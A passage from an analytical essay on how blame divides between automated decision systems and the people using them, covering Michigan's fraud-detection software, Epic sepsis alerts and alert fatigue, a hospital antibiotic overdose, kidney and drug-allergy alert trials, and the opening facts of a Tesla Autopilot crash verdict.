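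The third party may be several parties. In Michigan, the agency wrote the logic trees, the software company FAST Enterprises coded them, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. CSG recommended spreading earnings evenly when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible details. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. But CSG wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommendations, and it wanted claimants to get a questionnaire that explained the accusation and made clear that a reply was required. The agency adopted this averaging without these safeguards.

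Even CSG's version of human review would have favoured the computer's recommendations. Examiners would have had to send a case to a manager for approval if they disagreed with a recommendation, but not if they agreed. If they then accepted too many recommendations, it would look like automation bias, but part of the cause would be a procedure that made disagreeing more work.

FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone was responsible for the claimants' losses. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan disagreed, because a company can be a cause even when others contributed. However, the judge was deciding only whether the claimants could sue, which requires a weaker causal link than the but-for test does. FAST has a better argument under the but-for test, since the agency could probably have hired another firm to code the same rules.

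Legal immunity can also leave the managers' contribution unexamined. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the last two agency supervisors in the case could not be sued over the forms because they had not violated clearly established law (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The court did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional or whether the supervisors had directed their development.

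In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawful suspensions of their Centrelink payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). We can't tell from that number alone whether the fault lay in the software, in the way staff used it or in the rules they were given. A breakdown of the reasons, like the one Michigan published in May 2017, would be much more informative.

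## Sepsis alerts and clinicians who stop responding

Michigan's unemployment system could accuse someone of fraud without anyone reviewing the case, but a hospital's sepsis alert affects treatment only if a nurse or doctor responds to it. False alarms can therefore harm patients indirectly, if staff who have seen too many of them ignore a correct alert.

According to estimates in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, about 1.7 million Americans a year develop sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the organs), up to 270,000 of them die, and mortality rises by about 8% for every hour treatment is delayed. Early sepsis is easy to miss because a fast pulse or low blood pressure can have many other causes.

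Prediction models are meant to warn staff early. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a second in 2022. Every 15 minutes, the second model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the data in a patient's record. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

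The first model's alerts often gave clinicians information they already had. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the model in two Houston emergency departments. Only 7.6% of its alerts came within the six hours before sepsis began. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had started.

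### Why most sepsis alerts are false

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second model at four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 227,091 encounters, which were emergency department visits or hospital stays.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The second model's AUROC per encounter ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first model at every site.

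A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right, because it doesn't account for how rare the condition is. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. The site with the highest AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value, as these approximate figures for 1,000 encounters show.

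| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 64 | 18 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flags | 38 | 11 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model flags | 109 | 43 |
| Positive predictive value | 26% | 20% |

The model made far fewer false alarms in Cleveland, but there was also much less sepsis to find.

These figures count each patient once, however many times the score passed the threshold. Staff see something different, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. The typical patient at the University of Michigan had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked, for each score separately, whether sepsis began within the next four hours. It did after only 2% to 4% of the high scores.

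Some of the high scores that failed this test were early rather than wrong. In Oregon, about a quarter of all high scores belonged to patients who developed sepsis later in their stay, but only 2% came in the four hours before it began. An early warning can be useful if staff put the patient on a watch list, but it is less useful if it sends a doctor to the bedside before the patient shows any signs of sepsis.

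### The Tufts study and its lower scores

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts system hospitals near Boston. Counting each hospitalisation once, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

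They argue that the usual method of counting patients makes the model look better than it is, because it uses information that nobody has at the time. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

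The two studies largely agree on the number of false alarms. The Tufts figure corresponds to a positive predictive value of 4% over eight hours. Wong and colleagues found 2% to 4% over four hours and 3% to 5% over twelve. The per-encounter values of 13% to 26% are higher mostly because of the time horizon, the period within which sepsis must begin for an alert to count as true.

Local tuning is a better explanation than the time horizon for why the AUC for individual predictions was so much lower at Tufts. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted the model to their own past patients, while Tufts used the version that Epic supplies to everyone. Tuttle and colleagues cite another study of a locally tuned version, which had an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours. The time horizon can't explain the difference, because Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours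 and almost the same over twelve.

Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the untuned model did about as well as the tuned ones when each patient counted once. The averaging method may also matter. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission, so they compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Pooling all hours can therefore raise a model's measured performance if it scores new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day. That ranking is correct on average but gives clinicians little help in choosing between two new arrivals.

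Neither study measured harm from ignored alerts. The model at Tufts ran silently, so staff received no alerts. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts but did not examine whether staff responded or whether patients died as a result.

Their definition of sepsis would also have hidden the worst cases. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If staff ignored a correct alert and never treated the patient, the alert was counted as false. An alert could also be counted as correct because it had prompted those orders. This resembles the selective labels problem in the bail trial, since staff decisions affect which alerts are counted as correct.

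### How muting hides a true alert

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for several hours after each one. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would reduce the number substantially. They recommend muting but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance.

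Suppose a man comes to hospital with a broken hip, and pain makes his heart race. At 9 a.m. his sepsis score passes the alert threshold. A nurse examines him, finds no infection and dismisses the alert, which mutes the system until 5 p.m. At 2 p.m. he is developing pneumonia and his score passes the threshold again, but nobody sees an alert. The alert appears when the mute ends at 5 p.m., and sepsis begins at 6 p.m., so staff have had one hour's warning instead of four.

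Among the patients with sepsis whom the model caught at Tufts, the median warning was two hours, so a three-hour delay would have outlasted more than half of those warnings. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that muting most harms the patients who need the alerts, because people who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier in their stay.

The figure of 0.53 may make muting look worse than it is. If the man's sepsis had begun at 4 p.m., the 9 a.m. alert would have counted as true, because it came within eight hours of onset. If the calculation counts the muted hours that followed as hours without a warning, it treats them as failures even though staff had already received a correct alert. That would be too harsh if the nurse had responded to the first alert by watching him closely, but about right if she had dismissed it.

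The nurse did nothing wrong at 9 a.m., and she couldn't respond at 2 p.m. to an alert that did not appear. The model's false alarm and the hospital's mute are both but-for causes of the lost three hours. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting an alert override the mute when the score rises well above its earlier level.

### Distrust, workload and expected value

Clinicians may ignore alerts that hospitals don't mute. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% for how often clinicians override alerts. These figures come largely from warnings about prescriptions, and override rates alone are weak evidence of how often clinicians make mistakes. If 4% of alerts are true, a clinician who overrides 96% of them could be making no errors or could be missing every true alert.

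People usually attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, a term that covers several mechanisms, including learned distrust. Someone who has answered twenty false alarms has good evidence that the next one will be false too. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* distinguished this distrust from fatigue, saying that staff didn't rely on alerts because they didn't get effective ones, and that "there's no fatigue involved there".

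Workload can also keep clinicians from responding, because even those who trust the alerts may have no time to sort the useful ones from the rest. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, a study of clinicians who used the sepsis system in Epic's records, some said they dismissed alerts because the alerts interrupted urgent tasks. They also dismissed alerts when they disagreed with them or when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis.

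A clinician might also ignore alerts because answering them isn't worth the time. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *B* the benefit of responding to a true alert, and *T* the value of the time needed to check any alert. Responding is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than *T*. The benefit has to be more than four times the value of that time when one alert in four is true, and more than 25 times when one in 25 is true.

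Sepsis can kill, but a five-minute check takes time from other patients and has almost no benefit if the team already suspects sepsis. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them. Epic's second model may more often alert clinicians before they suspect sepsis. At the four health systems, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests that suggested they suspected sepsis.

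Under the expected-value rule, a clinician would answer either every alert of a given kind or none. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may instead match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, which is called probability matching. A clinician who did this exactly would answer 25% of alerts when 25% were true, and 4% when 4% were true. In the second case, if she couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, she would miss 96% of the true ones.

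### Whether more false alarms mean fewer responses

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians respond to fewer alerts as false alarms increase. Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood that a clinician accepted any one reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

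Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, and clinicians did not steadily lose interest in new reminders. Of the six new reminders that the researchers could follow over time, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. These findings are evidence against the idea that clinicians simply get used to an alert, and fit better with the idea that they distrust alerts that carry little information.

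The study was observational, comparing clinicians who received different numbers of alerts. Clinicians with more alerts may have had more complicated patients, for whom standard advice was less often suitable. The researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but they couldn't check which of more than a million alerts were appropriate, so they used repetition as a proxy.

Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite had mixed results. A review of override rates found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But in another study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

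In a third study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without any change in behaviour, so the drop doesn't show that fewer false alarms make people more responsive. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To measure alert fatigue, we need to know how often people respond to true alerts, but an override rate counts true and false alerts together.

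### Forty of fifty ignored alerts

An invented example shows what a strong dose effect would mean for dividing the harm. A hospital uses a sepsis model with one true alert in every four, and clinicians act on 90 of every 100 true alerts. It then switches to a model with only one true alert in every 25. The new model still raises 100 true alerts for the same patients, but clinicians now act on only 50 of them. In this example, clinicians can't tell true alerts from false ones before checking, and each check takes five minutes.

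| | One alert in 4 is true | One alert in 25 is true |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 100 | 100 |
| False alerts | 300 | 2,400 |
| True alerts that clinicians act on | 90 | 50 |
| True alerts that they ignore | 10 | 50 |
| False alerts that they act on | 270 | 1,200 |
| Time spent on checks | 30 hours | 104 hours |

The additional false alarms account for 40 of the 50 ignored alerts. These 40 are an indirect effect of the new model, because the false alarms change how clinicians respond. The new model has no direct effect on the number of true alerts, since both models raise the same 100.

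A committee that reviewed the 50 cases one at a time would probably blame the clinicians, because every file would show a correct warning that somebody ignored. The files would not include the 2,400 false alarms. The committee might recommend more training or discipline, although the clinicians now spend more than three times as long on checks as they did before, and acting on every alert would take 208 hours. If the hospital replaced the whole staff, the new clinicians would see the same alerts and would probably learn the same distrust.

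Blaming the model alone would also be a mistake. Clinicians ignored ten true alerts even when one in four alerts was true, so going back to the old model would not prevent those ten from being ignored. How clinicians respond to false alarms also depends on how long a check takes and who has to do it. Wong and colleagues suggest that nurses could screen patients at the bedside to separate true alerts from false ones. If this screening let through most of the true alerts and few of the false ones, doctors would have more reason to trust the alerts that reached them, even though the model was no better.

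As with the wrongful penalties in the benefits office, the two remedies overlap.Switching back to the old model would prevent 40 of the 50 ignored alerts, and having clinicians act on every alert would prevent all 50. By the same reasoning as with Ann's aspirin, the probability that staff would have acted under the old model is at least 80% for any one of the 50 patients, though no one could learn this from that patient's own file.

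An ignored alert also does not always harm the patient, because staff may already have started treatment, as they often had in Houston. If that was true of half the 40, then 20 patients would have missed a useful warning because of the additional false alarms, and only some of them would have become sicker as a result.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Noisy alerts can still help patients, and the largest trial suggests that one system did. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) tested an alert on 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. In this stepped-wedge trial, the alert first ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had it.

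The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not a trained model. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and the physician to acknowledge it. After an alert, patients on wards where it was visible were 30% more likely to have a blood test for lactate, which helps detect sepsis, and more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered. Their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

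That result depends heavily on the adjustment. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, an appraisal of the trial, gives almost identical raw death rates of 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients with the alert arrive later than most patients without it, and this trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% in the other group. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but the result could change if the adjustment were done another way.

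Some other outcomes were worse with the alert. Patients had higher odds of needing an emergency resuscitation team, starting dialysis and catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. If these differences are real, they may partly reflect treatment that patients didn't need. Clinicians who respond to every alert would avoid the harm caused by ignoring true alerts, but they might cause more harm through unnecessary treatment.

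Smaller trials mostly show faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with 60% with a conventional one.

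Not every trial found a benefit. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. In that trial, 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other met the main treatment goal. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomised studies with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Their search ended before the JAMA trial appeared, and that trial's result falls well within this interval.

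Two non-randomised studies suggest why the response matters. One, which Taj and colleagues also describe, followed the COMPOSER alert in two emergency departments. Only about 20% of its alerts were correct, but each nurse received fewer than two a month. Sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after the departments introduced it. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when nurses acknowledged the alert and said they would notify the physician immediately.

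The other study, of an alert called TREWS, comes closest to measuring the harm from ignored alerts. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. Slow responses may not account for all of that difference, because clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the diagnosis is clear and hesitate when the patient has several confusing illnesses, which could themselves make death more likely. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious for this reason.

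A trial that compares an alert with no alert also uses a different baseline from the invented example. The noisy model gave 50 of the 100 patients a warning that staff acted on. Without an alert system, none would have received a warning, so a trial could correctly find that the model helped. The better model would have given 90 patients a warning that staff acted on, so 40 patients missed out because the noisy model was used instead. They were still no worse off than with no alert system, unless staff had come to rely on the alerts and watched patients less closely.

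## Harm after correct medical alerts

Patients can come to harm after a correct alert if someone dismisses it or if the response doesn't help them. In 2013 a doctor in San Francisco dismissed a correct warning about an antibiotic dose, and a boy took about 38 times as much as he should have. In a later trial, almost every alert about kidney damage was correct, but patients did no better with the alerts than without them. Both kinds of alert follow fixed rules that people wrote, unlike Epic's sepsis models, which learned from past patients' records.

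### An antibiotic order in the wrong unit

Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, went to a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. That evening he was supposed to take one pill of the antibiotic Septra. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) reviews a book about the case by Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF physician, and traces the error to the order screen. A pharmacist asked the resident (a doctor in training) to change her order to 160 mg. She typed 160, but the screen had kept the unit from her original order, so she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram Pablo weighed.

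The error multiplied the dose by Pablo's weight in kilograms. The order came to 38½ pills, which some accounts round to 39, so he must have weighed about 38.5 kg.

When the resident signed the order, a warning about the dose appeared and she dismissed it, according to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons. The order went back to the pharmacy, where a robot dispensed the pills. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward and had only given Septra as a liquid or through a drip. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her, but the head nurse was busy and she decided not to ask. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan confirmed the dose. Pablo swallowed all the pills. He later felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), then had a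 seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The scan compared the pills with the order, so it could not reveal that the order was wrong. It looked like independent confirmation but repeated an earlier error, as did the photo lineups that followed face searches.

### Which steps were but-for causes

| What happened | Alternative | Would the alternative have prevented the overdose? |
|---|---|---|
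| The pharmacist asked for a new entry | The original order stands | Yes |
| The screen kept mg/kg | The screen switches to mg | Yes |
| The resident dismissed the warning | She reads it and corrects the dose | Yes |
| A robot dispensed the pills | A pharmacist counts them by hand | Probably |
| The scan confirmed the dose | There is no scan | Uncertain |
| The nurse gave the pills | She asks the pharmacy first | Very probably |

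At least three steps were each a but-for cause of the whole overdose, so their shares add up to 300% or more. One was the pharmacist's request, which was careful and correct. It contributed to the overdose as surely as dismissing the warning did, but nobody would blame the pharmacist for it.

Whether the robot was a but-for cause of the harm depends on what a person would have done in its place. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) thinks a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills would probably have questioned the order. Whether the scanner was a but-for cause depends on what it is compared with. Without any scan, Levitt might have phoned the pharmacy or given the pills anyway. A scanner that also checked each order against a maximum dose would have stopped her, so compared with that scanner, the one she used was a but-for cause.

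The resident dismissed a correct warning from the computer system, and the nurse trusted a worthless confirmation from the same system. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are "so used to it being righter than we are". That explains the nurse's decision but not the resident's, and training staff to trust the computer less might have made the resident even quicker to dismiss the warning.

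### Why the resident ignored the warning

Colleagues had advised the resident to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety website. The advice was reasonable because, according to the primer, the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems have no clinical importance, and clinicians should ignore them in most cases. An eye surgeon quoted in EyeWorld had learned exactly where to click to dismiss such alerts, and worried that he would one day dismiss a real allergy warning the same way.

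The earlier useless warnings therefore contributed indirectly to the overdose, through the resident's response. They were probably also a but-for cause, but we can't be sure, because a busy doctor may dismiss even a rare warning.

PSNet recommends ranking alerts by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt. An alert for a dose 38 times too high would then look different from one for a dose slightly above the usual range, and the resident would not have needed to read every trivial alert to notice it. Hospitals can also change the settings that make such warnings necessary. In another case described by PSNet, a hospital's default schedule for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, was three times a day, and the hospital changed it to once a day after an error.

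### A kidney alert that was almost always right

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, occurs in about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of whether alerting doctors would help, with 6,030 adults at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

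The software checked each patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Patients entered the trial if the level rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week. The software then randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up with a link to a list of tests appeared whenever a doctor or anyone else who could write orders opened the patient's record. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis stopped seeing the pop-up for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the software logged the alerts without showing them.

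The alert was almost always correct because its rule was also a standard definition of the condition. Of the 6,030 patients it identified, only 11 did not have the condition, and laboratory errors explained all 11 cases. The positive predictive value was therefore 99.8%.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, received dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alerts are therefore very unlikely to have achieved the 20% reduction that Wilson and colleagues had considered enough to justify interrupting doctors.

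Doctors changed their care only slightly in response to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, ordered urine tests for 17.0% and 14.9%, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%. About 24% of patients in each group saw a kidney specialist. The condition also has no proven treatment, so even doctors who took every alert seriously might not have been able to help much.

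As in the Dane County bail trial, random assignment means that any difference in outcomes beyond chance is an effect of showing the alerts. That includes any harm from what staff neglect while dealing with a pop-up, so the trial measured the alert and the response together. If more patients die with alerts, we can't tell from the trial whether a better alert or a better response would have saved them. To find out, researchers could also randomise the response, for instance by giving some wards a fixed treatment plan to follow after each alert.

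### More deaths at two hospitals

The overall result concealed a large difference between the four teaching hospitals and the two others.

| Deaths within 14 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, the risk of death was 1.82 times as high with alerts as with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), or about 27 more deaths than expected from the usual-care rate. The teaching hospitals had about 28 fewer deaths than expected, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

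Several facts suggest that the excess is real. A difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand (*P* = 0.003). Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk to 1.58 but did not eliminate the excess. The death rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low either, since the rate among such patients at these two hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial.

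But Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and the most striking of 31 comparisons will often look significant by chance. The researchers had planned to test whether the alerts' effect differed between the six hospitals, and for deaths that test gave a borderline result (*P* = 0.05). The two hospitals may also differ from the others in many ways besides teaching.

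Nobody has found how the alerts could have killed these patients. Wilson and colleagues suspected that additional fluids had overloaded patients' circulation, so they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured change. Fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did medication, specialist consultations, the type of staff who saw the alerts or the number of other alerts. In the whole trial, the alerts raised the share of patients with fluid drips by less than 4 percentage points, while the death rate at the two hospitals rose by 7 points. If drips increased by a similar amount at those hospitals, they could not account for all the additional deaths, even if every additional drip had been fatal.

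The analysis could have missed a real cause because it included only 92 deaths and the staff's responses weren't randomised. It also couldn't test every possibility. The alerts might have distracted staff from more urgent care, or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. Larger hospitals might have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught the resulting mistakes.

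Wilson and colleagues say these results should only generate hypotheses, but they go further than their evidence when they write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". The excess deaths are a good reason for hospitals to track mortality when they introduce such an alert, but they don't establish that this one caused 27 deaths.

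### Other studies of kidney alerts

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, summarises earlier studies of kidney alerts. Seven of ten non-randomised studies found that patients did better with alerts, but three randomised trials were less favourable. One of these, from 2015, found more dialysis among surgical patients with alerts. Part of the difference may arise because non-randomised studies that compare the periods before and after an alert's introduction can mix its effect with those of other improvements in care over the same years.

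*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality. With alerts, fewer patients got worse but more received dialysis, which could have been either timely or unnecessary.

An alert that gives doctors something specific to do may work better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied patients taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that the trial had more than 5,000 participants and that doctors who saw the alerts stopped these drugs more often. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but this finding deserves as much caution as the finding about deaths at the non-teaching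 hospitals.

### When an override is the right decision

Many overrides are not mistakes, though the San Francisco resident's clearly was. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert.

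Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely. The lower figure is better supported because it includes only alerts for patients who had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The other 18% were for patients who had received it only before then, and in some of these cases that earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Even the 52% relies on presumed tolerance, because the researchers checked whether patients had received the drug but not how they reacted.

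To judge whether an override was appropriate, reviewers compare it with the patient's record. They can check whether the patient has taken the drug before, and whether the recorded reaction was an immune response, such as hives, or a side effect, such as nausea. They also look at the reason the prescriber gave, but that reason is weak evidence. The most common reason in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", and physicians there said they often picked a meaningless option to get past the alert.

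Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of earlier use. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Prescribers seem to have overridden almost every alert, so even if most of the overrides were appropriate, many may have been appropriate by luck.

The override rate can't show how much harm follows. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried about six times the risk of an adverse drug event that appropriate ones did. Suppose two hypothetical hospitals have the same number of alerts and the same override rate, and that 0.5% of appropriate overrides and 3% of inappropriate ones lead to such an event. The hospital with more inappropriate overrides would have more adverse drug events from overrides.

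| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Adverse events after appropriate overrides | 45 | 25 |
| Adverse events after inappropriate overrides | 30 | 150 |
| Total adverse events | 75 | 175 |

Hospital B has more than twice as many adverse events as Hospital A. At Hospital A, most events follow overrides that reviewers would approve, since an appropriate decision can still turn out badly.

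Obeying an alert can also delay care. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, a PSNet summary from 2016, describes a trial of an alert that all but prevented doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic in Septra. Penn Medicine reports that doctors who received the alert responded as desired about four times as often as the control group, whose rate was 13.5%. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them was harmed as a result.

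Some overrides result from an alert's timing or purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. One reminded physicians to verify a patient's medications, but it often appeared before the pharmacist had finished an earlier step, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Other alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulators, and retraining staff would not have fixed either problem.

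### From fixed rules to learned models

None of these studies tested a learned model, and their override rates don't reliably predict how clinicians would respond to one. A doctor can check a kidney alert against two creatinine results, or an allergy alert against the patient's record. A risk score that combines dozens of inputs is harder to check, so doctors may dismiss or accept it too easily.

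Reviewers would have the same difficulty. If a model predicts kidney injury two days ahead and a doctor overrides it, reviewers can't look up whether the prediction was correct. They have to wait for the outcome, which treatment may have changed. A faulty rule is also easier to repair than a learned model. The Alabama hospital could add one condition to its rule to stop alerts for drugs that a patient has taken safely since the allergy was recorded. It could put the same filter on a learned model's alerts, but correcting the model itself would usually require retraining.

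The problem of how people respond to alerts also applies to learned models. A learned model that detected existing kidney injury perfectly would be barely more accurate than the rule in the trial, so with the same alert and the same responses it would probably help patients no more. Response rates can also change without any change to the software. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an unchanged alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply around the time the clinic ended universal masking.

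A learned model might help more by predicting which patients would benefit from an alert. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts for children's specialists, describes an attempt to do this by applying uplift modelling to data from the 2015 trial. The patients who seemed most likely to benefit included older people, women and those with lower initial creatinine, whose kidney injury tended to develop more slowly. Testing this would require a new trial that uses the model to select patients, then randomly assigns alerts among them.

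## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and the legal division of fault

A court that awards damages often has to divide the fault between the parties, whereas a hospital can study an ignored alert without deciding who was at fault. In August 2025, in Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed while the driver supervises.

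### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the largely undisputed facts. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

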